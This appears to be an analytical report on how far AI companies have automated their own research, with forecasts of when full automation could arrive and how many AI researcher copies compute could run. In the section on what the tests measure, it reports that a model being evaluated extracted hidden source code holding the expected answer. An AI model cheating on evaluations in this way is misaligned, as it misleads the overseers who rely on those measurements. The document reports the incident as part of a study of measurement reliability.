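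METR had criticized Anthropic's measurements before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which argued, partly from a survey of employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected that the survey's sample was small, that its questions and their framing were poor, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also said the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. METR accepted the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. Much of Anthropic's evidence, including its research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

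In February, Anthropic used its staff's opinions as evidence that AI could not yet do their jobs. By October, staff opinions strongly suggested the opposite. Anyone who thought the first survey was too weak to be reassuring should be equally cautious about treating the later polls as proof of a very large speedup.

### What the companies count

Anthropic publishes several measures of its own automation. The first four in this table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, some of them as reported by Tom's Hardware, which notes that the company supplied the figures and that nobody has audited them. The last comes from a September 2026 Anthropic post about the pace of AI development.

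| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer, compared with earlier years | 1x | 8x, second quarter of 2026 |
| Claude's success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May 2026 |
| How much faster a model can make a piece of training code run | About 3x, May 2025 | About 52x, April 2026 |
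| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its shared codebase. The first measure shows who typed the code, but engineers still direct and review much of Claude's work. The second measures quantity, and Anthropic says that eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The test of training code is more objective because it measures how fast the program runs. But engineers have presumably already optimised the code for a real frontier training run, so a model would have much less room to improve it.

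The share of work that Claude leads is the most relevant figure here because it measures who carries a piece of research through. It rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure may also include work that no one would have done before. If researchers now give Claude experiments they used to skip, Claude's share rises even when the researchers do as much as ever. A quarter of the work also may not be a quarter of its value, since Claude could lead many routine projects while people make all the decisions about the next model.

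On 6 September 2026, in a post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the milestone of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

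The two companies' measures can't be compared directly, because Anthropic counts the share of its work in which Claude takes the lead, while OpenAI describes the hardest kind of task its system can usually handle. A company could reach OpenAI's milestone and still use the system for only a small part of its research.

### Why a twelvefold gain for staff can mean a twofold gain for the company

The largest estimates come from employees. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought, by clicking on emoji. Even if the answers were accurate, they would not contradict METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration.

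When a researcher becomes more productive, much of the gain is lost at each of two steps before it affects her company's progress. First, improving software also requires experiments, which still have to wait for chips and then run. Second, effective compute depends on both software and physical compute, and physical compute doesn't grow faster when she works faster.

The earlier example, in which compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency 3x, shows how much this matters. Suppose that research labour and experiment compute are equally important to software progress, so that its pace rises with the square root of labour. If everyone's work became 12 times as productive, software would improve about 3.5 times as fast, since $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$. Physical compute would keep growing 4x a year. The pace of overall progress, compared with the old pace, would then be

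$$\frac{\ln\left(4 \times 3^{\sqrt{12}}\right)}{\ln(4 \times 3)} \approx 2.1.$$

Effective compute would grow about 180x a year instead of 12x. Twice the old pace would be 144x (12 times 12), so a twelvefold gain in labour would make overall progress only slightly more than twice as fast.

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from the company's progress to its staff. She estimates that for overall progress to double, software has to improve two to three times as fast, which requires 4 to 9 times as much research labour. She then raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner and keeping up the pace takes still more labour. This is close to the staff's estimate, although she warns that the true number could be substantially higher or lower. The agreement isn't strong evidence for either figure, because her calculation assumes that labour and experiments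 matter equally. If experiments matter more, a twelvefold gain in labour would speed up the company by less than her calculation implies.

It is also unclear whether staff mean the same thing by "12 times as productive" as Cotra does. She means that a researcher gets as much done as if she could think, read, speak and type ten times faster. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already used this stricter meaning when Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos. The test in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is whether Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI assistance but technical staff who could do four hours' work in every hour, meetings included. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely. An engineer who now runs 12 times as many experiments might honestly report a twelvefold gain and still fail this test, because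 she would have run the most promising experiments first even without AI.

Another way to estimate staff productivity is to measure how much code staff produce. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold increase in merged code would imply if each new line were worth as much as an old one. In all of his models, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the one about the value of a line is doubtful because AI systems can easily write long-winded code.

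Controlled experiments would be more reliable than the evidence above, but they are becoming harder to run. METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR began a larger trial that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the new data. Many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to do any tasks without AI, and those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. It is also hard to measure how long a task takes when a developer runs several agents at once. The early slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how AI tools affect developers' speed in late 2026.

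### What happens when agents do the research alone

If AI systems were close to replacing researchers, they should be able to turn a research question into a paper that experts accept. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested this by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the results.

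The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and both companies have since built better models. The design is still valuable because the agents had no score to raise and had to decide for themselves which results would answer the question, which most benchmarks don't test.

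These failures are compatible with METR's findings about Anthropic. Agents that can do all of the engineering, but can't be trusted to choose experiments or interpret the results, are very useful to a researcher who can do both. She can try ten ideas in the time she used to spend on one, and throw out the bad results herself. This would speed up her company's research even though the agents would fail at every project without her.

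### Partial automation, at one company

AI research at Anthropic, and probably at OpenAI, is at an early stage of partial automation. AI systems write most of the code and complete some projects under supervision, while people choose the directions and judge the results. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and that its independent contributions still account for less of the speedup. AI systems show early signs of working more independently in several parts of model training. None of the evidence shows full automation, and estimates of how soon it might follow rely on extrapolating these short trends.

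It is unclear how far METR's findings apply to other companies. The lower estimate of 1.4x, which includes other companies' models, could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, in which case its progress should slow once it has caught up. METR suggests that rivals may instead have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, making Anthropic's earlier models look worse than they were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but according to Rodriguez he ended up convinced.

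Public data may also be a poor guide to what other companies are doing. Much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration at Anthropic came from models it had not released. If OpenAI or Google were speeding up in the same way, their released models might not show it for months.

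## How much training compute full automation would take, and by when

Forecasters estimate the date of full automation in two main ways. Some work out how much training compute it would take to produce an AI system that can do all the work of AI research, and then when a company could carry out a training run that large. Others take a measure of what AI systems can already do, such as the length of the tasks they complete, and use its past growth to project when it would reach the level that research requires.

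### Estimating a compute threshold

Cotra made the best-known estimate of a compute threshold in 2020, when she worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She used "biological anchors", facts about brains and evolution that suggest how much computation it takes to produce human-level intelligence. One anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which is about $10^{24}$ operations over thirty years if the brain performs about $10^{15}$ a second. The highest anchor is all the computation our ancestors' nervous systems performed during evolution, about $10^{41}$ operations. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, her median estimate was $10^{35}$ FLOP, which led her to expect human-level AI around 2050. She later moved the date to about 2040.

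The lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the median is very uncertain. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs in its first thirty years. The largest training runs now use about a thousand times that much, and the resulting models still can't do all of AI research. The highest anchor, based on evolution, is harder to test, but evolution searches inefficiently, and engineers can presumably find a more direct route.

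Cotra stated the threshold in terms of 2020 software, and better software lowers it. If software efficiency has tripled every year since then, it was about 730 times higher by 2026, and a training run of about $1.4 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP would now be equivalent to one of $10^{35}$ FLOP with 2020 software.

Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023) extends Cotra's approach with feedback loops in which AI systems attract investment and help with research. He estimates that training an AI that could do all human jobs would take between 1 and 9 orders of magnitude more effective compute, most likely about 4, than training one that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value.

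According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson set the upper end of this wide range by taking the compute gap between the models of his time and Cotra's median and subtracting 3 orders of magnitude, because those models seemed far from doing 20% of jobs. The lower end is based on differences in human brain size, which suggest that less than one order of magnitude of compute separates the least able people from the most able.

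Davidson expected AI to cross the gap in about three years. If effective compute grows 12x a year, as in the earlier example, crossing the gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes about 3.7 years, even without extra help from AI. If growth in physical compute fell to 1.5x a year while software kept improving 3x a year, it would take about six years.

Davidson's model also shows how hard these forecasts are to get right. He guessed that investors would "wake up" to AI around 2034, and Astral Codex Ten called this far too conservative soon after he published it.

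### Which thresholds a company could reach by 2030

The largest published estimate for a single training run is the informal figure of about $10^{27}$ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. Epoch AI's feasibility study put the largest run possible by 2030 at about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, which is 200 times as large, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. If software also improves 3x a year from 2026 to 2030, it adds another 1.9:

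$$\log_{10}\frac{2 \times 10^{29}}{10^{27}} + 4\log_{10} 3 \approx 2.3 + 1.9 = 4.2.$$

Chan and colleagues use a faster estimate of software progress, in which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. At that rate, efficiency grows about 6.3x a year, or 3.2 orders of magnitude in four years, which raises the total to 5.5 orders of magnitude.

Cotra's median threshold is 5.1 orders of magnitude above the Mythos run. At the slower rate of software progress, a company would still be short of it in 2030 by a factor of about eight. At the faster rate, it would reach the threshold shortly before 2030. If today's best models could already do 20% of jobs, a company could just close Davidson's most likely gap of 4 orders of magnitude by 2030 at the slower rate. It could not close a gap of 6 by then at either rate.

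Missing the threshold by a factor of eight might not cause a long delay. If compute then grew 1.5x a year and software kept improving 3x a year, a company would close the gap in about 17 months. If software progress also slowed to 1.5x a year, closing the gap would take more than two and a half years.

Cotra and Davidson estimated the training compute needed for AI to do all human jobs. Automating AI research alone may take less, but nobody has a comparable estimate for it. Their approach also assumes that a model's effective training compute determines what it can do. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, still bases its forecasts on this assumption but calls the idea of a single number for training compute "increasingly fraught".

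### Extending the time horizon

Cotra now forecasts from a capability trend, the growth in METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to her *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the longest measured horizon was about five hours when she made her forecasts for 2026, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, her forecasts already seemed much too conservative to her. By May, according to Clark, she thought that 100 hours by the end of 2026 wasn't unreasonable.

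A project that takes one researcher three months is about 500 hours of work. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so horizons had to grow by a factor of 42, or 5.4 doublings, to reach that length. If horizons double every 4 months, as they have done recently, models can complete half of such projects about 22 months later, in late 2027. If horizons double every 7 months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, models reach that point in spring 2029.

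Chan and colleagues extrapolate from a doubling time of about three months and tentatively conclude that AI systems will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. By the calculation above, three-month doublings would reach 500 hours in mid-2027, so their date leaves about a year for slower progress or longer projects.

### Success rates and real research

A model with a three-month horizon fails at half of three-month projects. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the recent trend, argues that users need a higher success rate when failures are expensive or hard to notice. A researcher can discard a broken experiment and start again, but a subtle mistake in the design of a frontier training run could waste months of compute.

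Forecasters can instead use METR's 80% horizons, which are shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts this horizon at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Extrapolating from that figure moves the date for three-month projects to between summer 2028 and spring 2030. Even an 80% success rate is low when each project depends on the one before. At that rate, ten such projects in a row will all succeed only about one time in nine.

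Naam's main objection is that AI systems do much worse on real research than on tests. Using data from inside the companies, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 to 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the work might be up to ten times as fast. But that difference is too small to explain the whole gap.

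OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November as an update to the company's September post, provides a starting point for real work at a lower success rate. In October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours. The dates for three-month projects depend heavily on the starting point:

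| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success: 12 hours in February 2026 | Late 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| METR's tests, 80% success: 4 hours in April 2026 | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| OpenAI's research, about 50% success: 3 hours in October 2026 | Spring 2029 | Early 2031 |
| OpenAI's research, 80% success: 16 minutes in October 2026 | Mid-2030 | Early 2033 |

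It is also unclear how quickly performance on real work is improving. Naam says that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could finish about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be improving faster at long tasks than they are becoming reliable at short ones, or researchers may have learned which tasks to give them.

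An average success rate also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Full automation would require agents to do well at both.

### What the tests measure

METR's tests are mostly software tasks with clear goals and results that can be checked automatically, so they are a poor guide to research taste. METR published a new edition of its measurements on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed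 new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

However, the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas, on tasks with verifiable answers. This suggests that models can learn some research taste, but a researcher often has to choose a direction long before anyone can verify the choice.

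The older test suite could not measure long horizons well. When METR (2026) revised it in January, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose only from 14 to 31. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR called the suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of the tasks. METR has said that readings above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable, so Opus 4.6's 12 hours is close to the limit, and any extrapolation to 500 hours goes far beyond what the suite could measure.

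Cheating makes the measurements even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The same proportional increase in task length may be harder for AI to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

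Models passed through this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which probably made their progress look faster than it was. But it can't explain the more recent trend, which lies entirely beyond that stretch. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, and models reached 12 hours by February 2026, so the horizon doubled every three to four months.

### How slower compute growth could bend the trend

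All of these trends come from years when compute grew rapidly. *METR Time Horizons* says that training compute and time horizons both grew 3–4x a year. If longer horizons depend on growing compute, extending the trend past a compute slowdown will give dates that are too early.

Suppose that horizons double every 7 months until January 2029, when growth in compute falls from 4x to 1.5x a year and growth in horizons slows in proportion, to one doubling about every two years. Starting from METR's 80% horizon, models would not be able to do three-month projects until mid-2033, three years later than the simple extrapolation. If horizons instead doubled every 4 months, models would reach that point in summer 2028, before the slowdown began. A moderate difference in the pace of progress before the slowdown would therefore change the date by five years.

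The same forum post gives a reason to think the dependence is weaker. In 2024 and 2025, horizons grew about 10x a year, although compute costs weren't growing any faster than before. The post attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts. This training started from a small base, so developers could expand it quickly without using much of their total compute. According to the post, the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute.

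However, research can speed up before models reach very long horizons. The post predicted that models would reach six-month horizons in early 2028 at the current pace, and that these models would make AI companies' research about twice as fast. METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had already roughly doubled by October 2026. Such an early acceleration could partly offset slower compute growth.

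### Using the speedup of engineers instead

The AI Futures Project combines both methods. It estimates the effective compute required for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It originally based this estimate on time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does.

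The project now prefers to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest version, the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated in mid-2026 that engineers were working 2x as fast, that the gain was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20x. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

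$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

or until about spring 2028.

The result depends much more on the starting speedup than on the final one. If an Automated Coder corresponds to a 32x speedup instead of 20x, it arrives only three or four months later. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound for the current speedup was 1.04x, and starting from there, reaching an Automated Coder would take almost four years, until early 2030.

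The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. The speedup reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, but the first figure came from heavy users of its coding tool and the second from a separate survey of staff. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time than these surveys imply, partly because other researchers he respects thought progress was slower.

The project finds it encouraging that forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all give similar dates for an Automated Coder. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choices.

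### Current forecasts

The project has moved its dates both earlier and later as new evidence has come in. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An earlier version of the model predicted a similar but somewhat stronger milestone for December 2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland's median was 2030. Lifland thinks his instinct to forecast later dates than that version was probably right.

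After METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November, several forecasters moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mother Jones also notes that the forecasters most worried about AI belong to a small community, and that outsiders dispute many of their premises. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters who chose earlier dates were right to do so, but that some went too far. He also asks why they needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months.

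Broader groups of forecasters give later dates, partly because they are predicting different milestones. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The prediction site Metaculus asks separately about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system".

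| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can do all of AI research | At least about 50% in 2027, as Mowshowitz's reply implies |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, mid-2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
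| Chan and colleagues | Months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028, as a tentative extrapolation |
| Clark | AI that could build its own successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
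| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |

An Automated Coder would not be full automation, because people could still be better at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Clark's milestone is closer to full automation, but he says the first demonstration might use a model well below the frontier, since frontier models are much more expensive and take many people's work. OpenAI's date is a goal the company is planning for, with no probability attached. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its experts in April and May, months before METR's assessment, and its milestone covers far more than AI research.

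Forecasts specifically about AI research cluster between 2027 and 2030, which is also when many analysts expect growth in training compute to slow. But these forecasts are not independent. Clark relies on METR's time horizons, as do Chan and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project gives them some weight. The latest revisions also all respond to the same report about one company.

### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

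The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, an assumption that became less realistic in 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and that AI executives jointly called for a slowdown in research.

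So far the delays have been short compared with the other uncertainties. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but had instead released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, as Mowshowitz describes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A delay of a few weeks can't change a forecast much when assuming a 7-month doubling time instead of a 4-month one moves the date by more than a year.

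A long pause would matter far more. Suppose a forecaster gives full automation a 50% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance that companies or governments will delay it past that date. If these are independent, the overall probability falls to 35%. They probably aren't, because companies and governments are most likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly. A pause would then tend to happen in the cases where automation would otherwise have come early, which would lower the probability further. Forecasts of when something will actually happen, like those on Metaculus, already include the possibility of such delays.

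A pause could also change whether automation comes before the compute slowdown. If developers stopped training frontier models for a year but kept installing chips, automation would come later while growth in compute slowed on schedule. The developers would resume with far more chips and could make up some of the lost time. But if investors cut spending in response to the pause, compute growth would slow earlier.

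## How many automated researchers the available compute could run

If a company automates AI research by one of these dates, the number of automated researchers it has will depend on how many copies of the model its chips can run. We can calculate this from a few inputs, one of which is uncertain by a factor of more than 30.

### The calculation

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. It contains billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and many large models use only some of them for any one token. Those are the active parameters. Each takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter. The number of copies is then

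$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{usable operations per second}}{2 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens per second per researcher}}.$$

Suppose a company has 500,000 chips that can each perform $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, about the top speed of an H100 at the low precision companies use to run models. (All the numbers in this example are round and illustrative.) Chips running a model often wait for data from memory, so assume they achieve 10% of their top speed. Together they perform $10^{20}$ useful operations a second. If the model has $2 \times 10^{11}$ active parameters, each token takes $4 \times 10^{11}$ operations, so the company can process $2.5 \times 10^{8}$ tokens a second.

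The company has the equivalent of 25 million researchers if one researcher's work takes 10 tokens a second, or 2.5 million if it takes 100.

These rates are averages over 24 hours, because chips can run all day and night. Ten tokens a second comes to 864,000 tokens a day, which is the number allotted to one person's working day. A "researcher" here therefore means an amount of work. The company could get the same total by running a tenth as many copies ten times as fast, if its hardware allowed that speed.

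### The inputs that matter most

Doubling any of these inputs either doubles or halves the result, so the least certain input matters most. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, gives a range for each:

| Input | Range for OpenAI | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, in H100-equivalents | 0.8–1.4 million | 1.75 |
| Share of top speed achieved when running models | 5–30% | 6 |
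| Active parameters of GPT-5 | 50–300 billion | 6 |
| Tokens that replace one person's working day | 240,000–8 million | 33 |

The last range is so wide because it comes from two methods. The first uses the speed of human thought. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so a model would need about that many tokens to do a day's work if its tokens were worth as much as a person's. The second uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

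The second method is more convincing because it measures the tokens needed to finish a piece of work. Its result also almost exactly matches the 10 to 100 tokens a second in the example. But most of those tasks are much shorter than a research project, and a model may need more tokens per hour of human work when the work is harder.

### Published estimates

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, it multiplied the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT sends each day by 4,000 tokens each, added a quarter for other customers, and got 20 trillion. Combining these approaches with both ways of counting a working day, it arrived at 7 million workers, counting only tasks that AI can already do.

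Chan and colleagues use the same method in the supplement to their paper, so their estimate is not independent. They assume OpenAI processes 10 trillion tokens a day and a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they get a range of 2 to 200 million. Their main text uses the bottom of that range when it says "at least millions".

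Their figure of 500,000 tokens is the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a METR benchmark of AI research tasks. It is probably too low an estimate of the tokens needed to replace a day of an expert's work. Eth and Davidson describe evidence that AI systems beat experts on some such tasks when both have two hours, but that experts do better when both have longer. If a model's eight hours of work was worth less than an expert's, replacing the expert would take more tokens.

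A rougher check avoids guessing the size of the model. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses the prices of AI services and chips to estimate that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks that models can already complete. At that rate, 500,000 H100s would do 24 million hours of work a day, the same as 3 million people working eight hours each.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 6.8 million workers for the whole world. One of its methods estimates how many AI workers could be employed with the money customers spend on AI services, about $90 billion a year. This method measures current demand more than how many researchers a company's chips could run.

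| Source | Chips counted | Workers | Tokens per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 7 million (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million) | 240,000 to 8 million |
| Chan and colleagues | The same company's, 2026 | 20 million (2 to 200 million) | 500,000 (50,000 to 5 million) |
| Eth and Davidson | The chips that train one frontier model, 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years | None given; each copy writes about ten words a second |
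| 01.me | The world's, early 2026 | 6.8 million | About 2.9 million |

Another approach is to divide a company's computing power by that of the human brain. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, OpenAI's chips for running models were equal to about 100,000 brains. That is about a sixtieth of Epoch AI's median estimate (its article gives a factor of 500, which doesn't fit its other figures). Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, but even this lower estimate is well above the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts as employees of all the frontier AI companies.

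### Why training a large model provides the chips to run it

Eth and Davidson count only the chips that trained the model. Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter for each token of training data, three times as many as running the model. If a company trains a model with $P$ active parameters on $D$ tokens in $T$ seconds, its chips perform $6PD/T$ useful operations a second. Afterwards, the same chips can process

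$$\frac{6PD/T}{2P} = \frac{3D}{T}$$

tokens a second. The size of the model cancels out. A larger model takes more operations per token, but the company also needed more chips to train it in the same time.

If training used 20 trillion tokens and took 100 days, the same chips could then run the model at about 7 million tokens a second, enough for 700,000 researchers at 10 tokens a second each. Eth and Davidson similarly estimated in March 2025 that such chips could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. The real number would be somewhat lower, because chips use less of their computing capacity when running models than when training them.

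The number of copies a company can run also rises as training runs grow. According to a rule that Eth and Davidson use, a company with 100 times as much training compute should make its model 10 times as large and train it on 10 times as much data. Each copy then takes 10 times as much compute to run, but the company has 100 times as much, so it can run 10 times as many copies.

A company that trains a model able to do all of AI research is therefore unlikely to lack the chips to run many copies. If automation takes a larger training run than people expect, it will arrive later, but the company will own more chips by then. The company would still have to decide how many of those chips to take away from customers and experiments.

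### Growth until 2030

Suppose the company in the example owned its 500,000 chips at the end of 2025 and tripled that number in 2026, matching the growth of the world's stock in 2025. The table compares continued tripling with growth of only 1.5x a year from 2027, which would be an early and severe slowdown. The model and the number of tokens per researcher stay the same.

| Growth in chips after 2026 | Researchers at the end of 2026 | Researchers at the end of 2030 |
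|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 7.5–75 million | 600 million to 6 billion |
| 1.5x a year | 7.5–75 million | 38–380 million |

The slowdown makes the automated workforce 16 times smaller in 2030, but it would still be thousands of times larger than the research staff of any AI company today. The main constraint a compute slowdown would put on automated research is therefore not a shortage of chips to run the researchers, though it might be a shortage of chips for their experiments.

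Better software could add more copies than new chips do. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13x a year since 2023. Cheaper computing power accounts for a factor of about 1.5. If better software accounts for the rest, the same chips could run almost 9 times as many copies of an equally capable model a year later. At that rate, better software would multiply the number of copies as much in about nine months as the slower chip growth would in four years.

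In practice, companies use much of this saving to run larger models or let them reason for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency and capability separately. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability increases the share of research tasks that AI can do.

### Why a million copies do less than a million times the work

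The calculation converts tokens into researchers at today's rates, but the first systems that can do all of AI research may need many more tokens to do the same work. Eth and Davidson consider a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, so a company that automated all of its research might add little more than the equivalent of its existing staff.

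That would improve as running costs fell. If efficiency doubles every six months, as they estimate, a thousandfold gain takes five years, and at 9x a year it takes just over three. They expect the gain to take less time because AI would already be speeding up software progress. But a company that reached this stage just as compute growth slowed could have a few years in which full automation made little difference.

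Even when each copy does as much as a good researcher, the copies may get in one another's way or repeat one another's work. Doubling the number of copies may therefore add little, because discovering the same thing a second time is worth almost nothing. Copies of one model are especially likely to repeat work because they have the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes.

Coordination takes effort too. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that communication effort grows with the square of a team's size. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. Organisations limit this communication by dividing the work among teams, but some researchers then won't hear about results they could have used.

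Some steps also have to follow one another. Suppose an improvement takes ten experiments, each lasting three days, and researchers need each result before they can choose the next experiment. The work takes thirty days however many researchers there are. If each experiment had only two possible outcomes, the company could finish in three days by running every possible follow-up at once, but it would have to run 1,023 experiments instead of ten. That would use more compute, which a company is short of during a slowdown.

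Running fewer copies at higher speed helps with some of this, though it doesn't shorten the three days. A copy that thinks ten times as fast can choose the next experiment sooner, and a smaller workforce is easier to coordinate.

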